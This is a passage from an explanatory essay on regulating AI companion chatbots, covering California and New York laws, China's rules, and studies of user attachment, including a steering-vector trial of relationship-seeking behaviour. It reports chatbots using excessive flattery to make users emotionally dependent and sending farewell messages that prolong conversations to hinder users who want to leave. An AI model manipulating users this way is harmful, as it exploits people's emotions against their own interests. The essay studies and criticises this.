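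A California law that Governor Gavin Newsom signed in September 2026 restricts how long minors can talk to chatbots and requires companies to alert parents if a chatbot detects a threat of self-harm, according to *California enacts laws restricting chatbots and banning teens from ‘addictive’ social media* (Lecher, 2026). OpenAI supported the law. A time limit is easier to enforce than a ban on flattery because a company can measure minutes exactly.

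Time spent is a poor measure of attachment, though. *AI Companions as Hyper Attachment and Caregiving Targets* notes that four weeks after the trial by Guingrich and Graziano ended, the word games had proved more habit-forming than Replika, yet nobody worries about emotional attachment to word games. A time limit would cut off a user who is absorbed in a homework tutor but not attached to it, and would not affect a girl who spends fifteen minutes every night telling a chatbot things she tells no one else.

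Trials that changed how a chatbot behaves have given mixed results. Kadambi and colleagues found that warmth made people feel closer to the chatbot, but Fang and colleagues found that an engaging voice had no significant effect on dependence.

*Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships* (2025) comes closest to testing a limit on relationship-seeking behaviour. The researchers adjusted a language model's internal activity to strengthen or weaken this behaviour, and randomly assigned participants to different strengths. At the end, they told participants that the servers would be shut down and let them say goodbye to their AI or leave at once. Choosing to say goodbye is a better sign of attachment than most questionnaires, because it takes effort and brings no reward.

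The relationship-seeking versions lost some of their appeal over the month, but signs of attachment to them grew, and people gained no detectable benefit to their psychological or social health. Moderately relationship-seeking versions were more appealing and produced more attachment than the most intense ones, perhaps because a chatbot that gushes is tiresome. A rule that only made companies tone down the most extreme behaviour could therefore make a chatbot more appealing and leave users more attached.

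Changing a chatbot can hurt people who are already attached to it. The Replika users whose companions changed overnight in 2023 did not feel protected by the change. China's rules address part of this problem by requiring companies to notify users, where they can, before closing a service. They also forbid chatbots from prolonging a conversation to hinder a user who wants to leave, which would rule out at least some of the farewell messages that De Freitas and colleagues found. Letting users leave when they say goodbye would probably upset very few of them, so this seems a good place for other governments to start.

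These protections depend on where the user lives. China forbids providers from using excessive flattery to make users of any age emotionally dependent, whereas New York's bans protect only minors. A New York company may offer the prohibited features to adults, but it must first check their age by some means other than asking them. Once the nurse had proved that she was over 18, her chatbot could tell her that it had missed her all day, but it would also have to tell her once a day that she wasn't communicating with a human.
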